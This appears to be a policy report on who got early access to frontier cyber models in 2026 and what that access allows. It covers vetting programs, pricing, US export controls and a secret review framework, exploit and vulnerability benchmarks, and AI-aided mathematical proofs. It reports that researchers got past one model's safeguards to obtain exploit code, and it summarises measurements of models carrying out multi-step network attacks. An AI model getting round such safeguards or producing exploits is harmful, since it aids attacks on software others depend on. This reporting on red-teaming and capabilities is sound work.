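OpenAI again restricted early access when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Its launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents the model as a major leap in security research. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks. Even members of Daybreak Red needed further approval, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory. The entry also says that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, above its predecessor's "High" rating, and planned to offer it to all Daybreak Red customers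 later. This is consistent with OpenAI's warning in April that models trained to be more permissive would need tighter limits, but it means that OpenAI's promise of broad access applies least to its strongest cyber models.

### What price and a good relationship add

Approval to use a model doesn't by itself give a customer much use of it. Customers on Pro, Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, must buy extra usage credits to use Mythos or Fable. On the Max and Ultra plans, the two models together can take up to half of a customer's weekly allowance, after which the customer must buy credits or switch to another model. Public release therefore doesn't make the strongest public model available to everyone, since some paying subscribers have to pay extra for it.

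Companies that use a model through the API pay by the token. TrustList gives the price of GPT-6 Cyber as $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written. In Anthropic's tests of Model 4, the model read about 10 million tokens and wrote 94,000 on the average coding task. A task of that size would cost about $209 at GPT-6 Cyber's prices, or as little as $30 if the model mostly reread text that OpenAI had stored from earlier steps, for which it charges a tenth as much. A bank could afford a thousand of these tasks, but a volunteer who maintains a free program probably could not.

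Anthropic offered the first members of Glasswing a total of up to $100 million in credits as well as access. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The full amount, split evenly among about 50 organisations, would give each about $2 million, enough for some 7,600 tasks of the same size.

Both companies have since offered subsidies to poorer defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, who can register their interest. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models. A project that receives only a scan gets the results but cannot direct the model.

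A close relationship with the developer can also bring earlier access. Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI let a group of trusted customers try it, and published praise from one of them, the security company SpecterOps. Such customers can influence the product too. After security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less, which completed 95.0% of advanced requests, up from 57.3%.

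Large customers may also have a contact at the company. Anthropic directs Bedrock customers who want an exemption from data retention to their account team, which also sends the form for Mythos to cloud customers with a committed contract. These are normal business arrangements, but they let established customers ask for exceptions when newcomers may have no one to ask.

### Do AI companies choose winners?

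The complaint against these programs is that a private company decides which businesses get a valuable tool, without published criteria or an appeal. Three of Glasswing's first members, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so any competitor Anthropic left out lacked a tool that its rivals could use. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also members, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep them happy.

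The list also has an innocent explanation. Billions of people depend on these companies' software, so fixing a flaw at Apple or Microsoft protects far more people than fixing one at a small firm. Anthropic said the partners' systems made up a very large part of what attackers could target. Either motive could have led to much the same list, and without published criteria outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

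The companies reply that vetting has to start with a small group and can widen as safeguards improve. Events since April largely support them. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and four months later anyone with relevant security work, identification and a paid plan could apply for Mythos. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

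The criteria are also much clearer. Red Team applicants can now consult a detailed list and see what they lack, although Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Glasswing's members had no equivalent list when RUSI asked what published criteria AI companies used.

RUSI also asked what excluded users can do, and they still have little recourse. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, which helps if the problem was a missing document. Reapplying does little for someone who thinks the rules are unfair or that Anthropic applied them wrongly, because Anthropic also decides the new application.

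Developers may also have to start widening access all over again with each stronger model. OpenAI already had a large program when it launched GPT-6 Cyber, but it started again with a few customers. Each restart gives the best-connected customers another head start, even if everyone else eventually catches up. Anthropic has promised approved customers its new models as they appear, and has added Mythos 5.2 to the program, so those customers may see fewer restarts. Anthropic would find that promise hard to keep for a model it considered much more dangerous.

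One remedy would be to let someone other than the developer decide who gets access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. It did not say whether that body would choose who gets access. When Anthropic merged its programs in October, it kept the decisions on the two lower tiers for itself and brought in an outside reviewer, the US government, only for the highest tier.

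## How do governments get early access and decide who else receives it?

Governments get early access to frontier models by testing them, by buying them and by using their legal power over the companies that build them. In 2026 the US government used all three methods. It also began to influence which other organisations got new models before the public, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. This put an outside check on the companies, but by autumn the government's criteria were harder to find out than the companies' criteria.

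A government can act as a tester, a user or a gatekeeper, and an argument for one role doesn't necessarily support the others. A tester needs a model only long enough to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. A user puts the model to work, for instance to find flaws in a tax agency's software, and benefits for as long as the access lasts. A gatekeeper decides who else gets the model. If a new model might help someone break into a power station, officials have a good reason to test it, but that doesn't show they should choose which power companies get it first.

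### The executive order of June 2

The White House almost issued its order on frontier models in late May. It had invited leading AI executives before abruptly postponing, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. The version in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that works as follows:

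1. The government develops classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
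4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the government's 30 days of early access as coming before public release. Under the order's text, they come before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. The government's lead over those partners is modest. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its capability index, 30 days of progress is about 2.4 points, roughly half the average gap between the company's internal and public models.

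The joint selection of partners probably matters more than the preview, because it gives officials a say in which hospitals, banks or software companies get a head start over their competitors. Outsiders cannot see the threshold that triggers the process, and the order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It also includes the clause, standard in executive orders, that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off the list can't rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

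President Trump's AI cybersecurity order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it "voluntary in form" but still a significant change, as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

The line between testing and use is less clear. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality and use, and leaves the details to the framework. An agency with insecure software of its own and access to a powerful model for 30 days would be tempted to do more than test the model.

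### The ban on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. At 5:21 pm on June 12, it received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The American companies that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their software also lost access.

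The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. The likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. Lawfare explains that these restrictions can apply inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China.

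Lawfare considered this legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the details fitted it badly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the directive covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, whatever their nationality or occupation. The letter included no explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

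The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research, and AsiaOne quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

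Officials had better grounds for a general worry about Fable's safeguards. A week before releasing Fable, Anthropic had doubted that any developer yet had adequate safeguards for such a model, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable's almost immediately. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else would get through. The published evidence suggests that little else would have, which makes barring nearly all of the world's population from the model look far out of proportion to the flaw.

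Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department did so after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the directive. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding, so the public version is slightly more restricted than before.

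### From approved customers to an unpublished framework

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For the next few days, government-approved organisations could use the model with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable, the safer version. This odd result came about because officials had vetted the organisations and knew who would be using Mythos. It was the clearest case in 2026 of exclusive access by government decision.

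The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI didn't name them. The government had made a request rather than issued an export order. OpenAI complied even though, by its own assessment, Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing recipients company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

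In July CNBC reported that this was becoming normal practice. Two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster that the administration was now dictating which organisations could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' AI releases.

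The two accounts are compatible. Officials can influence who gets a model early without formally approving its release, and a company is more likely to follow their suggestions when it has just seen a competitor's products suddenly become unavailable. But with only two anonymous sources, it is hard to say how often officials overruled a company's choice rather than agreed with it.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for it to be published. On September 10, CBS News reported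 that the framework was still not public.

Knowing the rules is also a form of privileged access. A large developer that has read the framework can prepare for the tests and plan its launch around the preview. A start-up may not know whether the rules will affect its model, and that uncertainty could deter investors.

Prospective customers had a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the "trusted partner" program in September as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and reports that people outside the administration were confused about the program. By the time of these reports, the government had not published requirements comparable to those Anthropic set out for its own cyber program in October.

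### The position in December 2026

The emergency restrictions have ended, but the voluntary arrangements behind them remain.

| US measure | Basis | Began | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | June 12 | Lifted on June 30 |
| Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | Government approval | June 26 | Mythos models open to applications since October 6 |
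| GPT-5.6 Sol for approved customers | Government request | June 26 | Limit over by August |
| Government preview and joint choice of partners | Executive Order 14409, voluntary | Framework completed by August 1 | Still unpublished on September 10 |

OpenAI expected the limit on Sol to last only weeks. By August even individuals could apply for Sol through Daybreak, so the list of about 20 customers no longer applied. Lifting the controls on Mythos didn't immediately restore everyone's access. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other American and foreign partners.

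Since then the administration has focused on safety inside the companies. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Duball interprets the pact as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

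On December 3, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the pact's goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Auditors might tell the public more about the models that companies keep for their own staff, but they may not report on who gets a model early, because the pact focuses on audits and internal controls.

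### The government as a customer

A government can get early access to test a model and still be slow to use it. On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. This was the first time any Mythos model had been available there, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Agencies apply through the same Cyber Verification Program as private companies. Private firms could apply from October 6, so a public body whose data had to stay in GovCloud waited almost eight weeks longer.

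GovCloud can also hold data covered by US arms-export rules, so the model can help protect military technology. Anthropic gives the example of an analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, who used Mythos Preview to check eight systems in twelve days. The firm says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Both companies sell to the government, so they have good reason to advertise the result.

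The government's most serious conflict with a supplier began over how it could use a model it already had. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the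 full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Each side has a reasonable argument about who should control a powerful model. An army is vulnerable if it depends on software its supplier can change or withdraw, and in a democracy elected officials rather than executives normally decide how the army fights. But a supplier's right to refuse to sell its product for a particular purpose is one of the few outside limits on what officials do with AI in secret. The Pentagon could have protected itself against dependence by buying from someone else. Designating Anthropic a risk also showed other suppliers what could happen to them if they refused. This bears on the fear, examined in a later section, that officials could use exclusive access to escape control.

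The US government has not treated Anthropic consistently. According to RUSI, Trump said in June that the company was no longer a national security threat. Three months later, his administration was still defending that designation. Two months after that, public agencies could apply for access to the company's strongest cyber model.

### What foreign governments can obtain

European access to Mythos has depended on an American company and the American government. RUSI notes that Trump signed his executive order on June 2, the same day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, whose members reportedly included the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Ten days later, the directive barred all foreign nationals.

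European leaders soon had a chance to object at the G7 summit in Evian, where they met both Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and nothing conclusive came of the meeting. The June 26 approval covered only US organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic gave no date for its foreign Glasswing partners to return.

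The EU has legal powers over frontier models, but they are better suited to testing the models than to using them. Article 91 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can require access for that purpose. The evaluation must either check compliance with the Act or investigate serious risks across the EU. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, too late to be used in the June dispute.

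RUSI calls the contrast with the US order "the heart of the matter". A developer can read the European grounds for access in a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified. But Article 92 grants access for evaluation, so it wouldn't let ENISA use Mythos to repair the software of European hospitals. It may also help little with a model that a company never offers in Europe. And companies are reluctant to give the AI Office voluntary access to their models because it can also penalise them.

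Britain has done better as a tester. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The institute therefore worked with the model before the public did and could warn the British government about what it found. But this privilege is narrow. Testing Fable's safeguards doesn't let a British electricity company use Mythos, and the directive, as Anthropic described it, contained no exception for allies.

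Countries that fear another cut-off can build their own models or use open-weight ones. RUSI mentions a European package on technological sovereignty and a British plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model involving the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock. Latin America has Latam-GPT, and Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI doubts that any of these efforts will bring full independence. American companies could still lose customers as a result, and China could gain influence in countries that find its models easier to get.

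### The security case and RUSI's three worries

The administration argues that defenders should get access first because the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A company that chooses partners by commercial value might easily overlook these organisations. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, which no single developer could do as well.

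There is also a case for keeping the threshold secret. Publishing it might show hostile states which abilities the United States finds dangerous, or help a developer tune a model to score just below it. And the government had grounds for concern. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, recalled that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different access. But it worries that a narrow group is settling these questions out of public view, and it expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

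Every company and government sets its own terms for access. Independent evaluators suffer most, because nobody has agreed how much access they need to judge whether a model is safe. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should provide "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. An evaluator may therefore get full use of one company's model but only a limited version of another's, and be unable to compare them fairly.

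The June directive made the problem of exclusion plain to everyone outside the United States. Exclusion can also affect Americans, such as the small developers left out of the framework's preview.

RUSI considers capture the more serious risk. Capture means that a government shapes what a company offers by dealing with it alone and under pressure. A company that the Pentagon has just called a risk has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. Companies may also agree willingly, because a close relationship can help them win government contracts. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale.

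Events after RUSI's analysis partly support this worry. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, teams to work on shared priorities, and significant computing power for official testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted the rest anyway. But it made the promises at the end of a government-imposed shutdown, so it is hard to know how freely it chose. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation applied equally to all frontier developers and a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

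RUSI would judge government access by long-standing rules of information security, such as giving people no more access than a task requires and ending it when the task is done. It asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable", and whether officials may examine only the abilities they are assessing. The executive order settles neither question. The framework might, but as of the last report, only the administration and the companies it had chosen to brief knew its contents.

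## What can people with better access do that others cannot?

The clearest measured advantage of privileged access is in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The advantage in finding those flaws looks smaller. In mathematics, staff of AI companies have used their companies' models to solve problems that no one else had managed to solve, but it isn't known whether a public model could have solved them too.

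### The right comparison

The relevant uplift is the gain over the best public model, for the same person with the same time and budget. Suppose a security tester finds 2 flaws a week by hand, 10 with the best public model and 12 with a restricted one. A study that compares the restricted model with no AI will report a sixfold gain, but the gain over the public model is only 20%. If the tester had found 3 flaws a week with the public model, the study would still report a sixfold gain, but the restricted model would give four times the output of the public one.

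Most uplift studies don't make this comparison because they set out to answer other questions. Safety researchers usually want to know whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine does. Economists who study programmers' productivity compare people who use AI with people who don't, or who use it less. Outside researchers also can't give half their volunteers an unreleased model. A developer could, but by the time it had recruited volunteers and analysed the results, the best public model would probably have changed.

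The public model also has to be tested with its safeguards on, since that is how the public gets it. OpenAI's test of its Daybreak models on advanced security requests came close to the right comparison, but it mainly measured which requests the models would refuse, and it involved no human users.

### Turning known flaws into attacks

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026, when only selected organisations had access to it. The review separates two skills a hacker needs: finding a flaw in the code and exploiting it, for instance by working out which inputs will let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

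To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. It then fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. A model that scores above the line is ahead of trend by the number of months the line would take to rise to that score. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

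The restricted model's lead over the public one was therefore closer to four months than seven, assuming both came out at about the same time. The intervals overlap, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger.

Epoch gives two reasons why some commentators had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. Several tests had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on some older benchmarks. Harder tests showed a gap between them. In Cooling Tower, a simulated network that a model must break into step by step, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built that test, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found the most significant improvement in attacks with many steps. On CyScenarioBench,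 another test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

These results come from models working alone, often under conditions that favour them. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that contributed most to the lead, gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off standard protections. A professional who already knows how to write exploits might gain less from Mythos than the scores suggest, and a less skilled person might gain more.

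### Finding the flaws

Mythos appears to have made an even bigger difference to finding flaws. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 average. The rise began just as Project Glasswing gave its members access to Mythos.

But Anthropic's free credits also let those members search for flaws much more intensively than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited OpenAI's models as well as Mythos.

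Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one new low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools.

Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. This could still save a lot of work, because people have to check whatever a model finds.

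### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

Anthropic itself also used Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and the results show how much work remains after a flaw is found. The table uses totals that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
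| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made a stricter count from the public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the ledger and the dashboard already differed in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard.

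By either count, discovery has far outpaced repair. Between September and November the models found another 11,813 possible flaws, while repairs rose by 15 in the ledger and 208 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure", which is too harsh because more than half of the reports first appeared in the ledger during those two months, and patches take time to write.

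Human checking is one bottleneck in finding vulnerabilities with AI. In October Anthropic wrote, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It has since sent many reports to maintainers without an outside check, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Stenberg received 45 such reports for curl. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Maintainers also judged the flaws less severe than Claude did, rating 51.3% of them high or critical, compared with Claude's 91.5%.

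A model that is better at finding flaws is therefore worth most to organisations with engineers who can act on the results. According to an early progress report by Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks' next release after it used Mythos contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger covers open-source software, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products. As a result, the ledger understates what Glasswing's members gained.

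Attackers don't face this bottleneck, because they need only one exploitable flaw, while maintainers have to check every report and repair every real flaw. Mythos is also particularly good at turning flaws into working exploits. But of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck could link to Anthropic's findings, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited so far.

### Famous problems in mathematics

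Security benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds at tasks people can already do, but in the autumn of 2026, AI companies' models did things nobody had done before.

| Result | Who had the model | Found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | October 18 | October 26 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | November 15–16 | November 20 |
| Four papers on lattice cryptography | Anthropic | Not known | November 30 |
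| Invariant subspace problem | Anthropic | Not known | December 2 |

The best-documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to Mills. He made the discovery late on a Sunday night and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it (Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026)). The public learned of it five days later. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

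To match Alpöge's result, an outsider would have needed comparable skill, time and computing power as well as the unreleased model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the model towards combining two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so a rival's published work helped him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in Quanta Magazine that he had guided Claude repeatedly over months. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which suggests that he had a great deal of computing power.

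The evidence is mixed on whether a public model could have produced the proof. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a publicly sold model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). This shows that experts can make major discoveries with public models. But Anthropic's staff turned to unreleased models for the Riemann hypothesis, and even those failed at first. In August Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it, though it had raised the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

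A fair test would give a public model the same problem, the same expert and the same computing budget. That test is harder to run now, because a model with internet access could look up the proof.

Less is known about how the companies produced the other results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company formalized the proof in Lean within a day of finding it and published it a week later. Mills attributes hundreds of OpenAI's proofs to an unreleased model, but doesn't name the individual proofs.

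The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, presented in a five-page paper, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). It is not known whether a public model could have found the answer to either problem.

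Where the dates are known, the companies held back their results for about a week or less, far less time than they hold back their models. Outsiders could then build on the results with ordinary tools. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the Riemann proof the day after its release. A day later he had written a 265-page working guide to it with Claude, Codex and Gemini (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). So better access mainly helped people make the discovery and get credit for it, and mattered much less for using it.

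However, this evidence is skewed because outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. A company gains prestige by announcing a famous theorem, but it might gain more by keeping a better way to train its own models secret.

### The advantage of knowing first

Early knowledge of a pure mathematical theorem is rarely valuable to anyone but mathematicians, but early knowledge of a discovery about encryption can be, because encryption protects other people's secrets.

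Lattice cryptography protects data with puzzles about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers, which could break many older codes. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) describes four Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography that present results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth presents a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

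Quasi-polynomial time is much faster than exponential time. For a problem of size *n*, an exponential algorithm might need 2ⁿ steps, and a quasi-polynomial one *n* to the power of log₂ *n*. If *n* is 1,000, the first needs about 10³⁰¹ steps and the second about 10³⁰. That is still far too many for today's computers, but it is close enough to feasible to worry people whose secrets must last for decades.

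If an AI company's model found a more serious weakness, one that breaks a system already in use, the company's staff could be the only people who knew for a few weeks. They could repair their own systems and quietly warn favoured customers. A dishonest employee, or a government that had learned of the weakness, could use it to read other people's messages. If the attack needed a quantum computer that nobody has built yet, the attacker could record the messages now and decrypt them later. Someone else who knew could sell shares in a firm whose products rely on the broken system.

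Once these people know about the weakness, they no longer need the model and can tell others in a short message. Restricting a model to fifty people therefore doesn't keep what they learn within that group. The advantage ends when the weakness becomes public and others have had time to repair their systems. It may end sooner if a rival's model finds the same weakness. This is quite possible, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra had also produced results in lattice cryptography by September.

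Anthropic's actual attack gave its staff much less power than that. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve. Anthropic published its findings, which gave everyone the same chance to prepare.

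In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work, and that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Secrecy may well protect the public, since publishing the details could help attackers. But people who know the details can decide which of their systems to replace first, while everyone else has only general advice.

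Anthropic knows of thousands of software flaws that nobody has repaired. Outsiders can partly check what it does with them through its ledger. Before Anthropic discloses a flaw, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details but lets outsiders confirm later that they haven't changed. The hashes help to show what Anthropic knew and roughly when, but not whether anyone used the knowledge in the meantime. The ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

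### Finance, business and politics

Anthropic's public share sale shows how early knowledge of AI progress could matter in finance. The company went public on November 19, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Alpöge had told Amodei about the Riemann proof four days earlier, and investors learned of it the day after the debut. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge as calling the timing of his announcement "horrible". The proof was good news for Anthropic, so people who bought shares without knowing about it probably lost nothing. If the news had been bad, such as a serious safety failure in an unreleased model, they could have lost a great deal.

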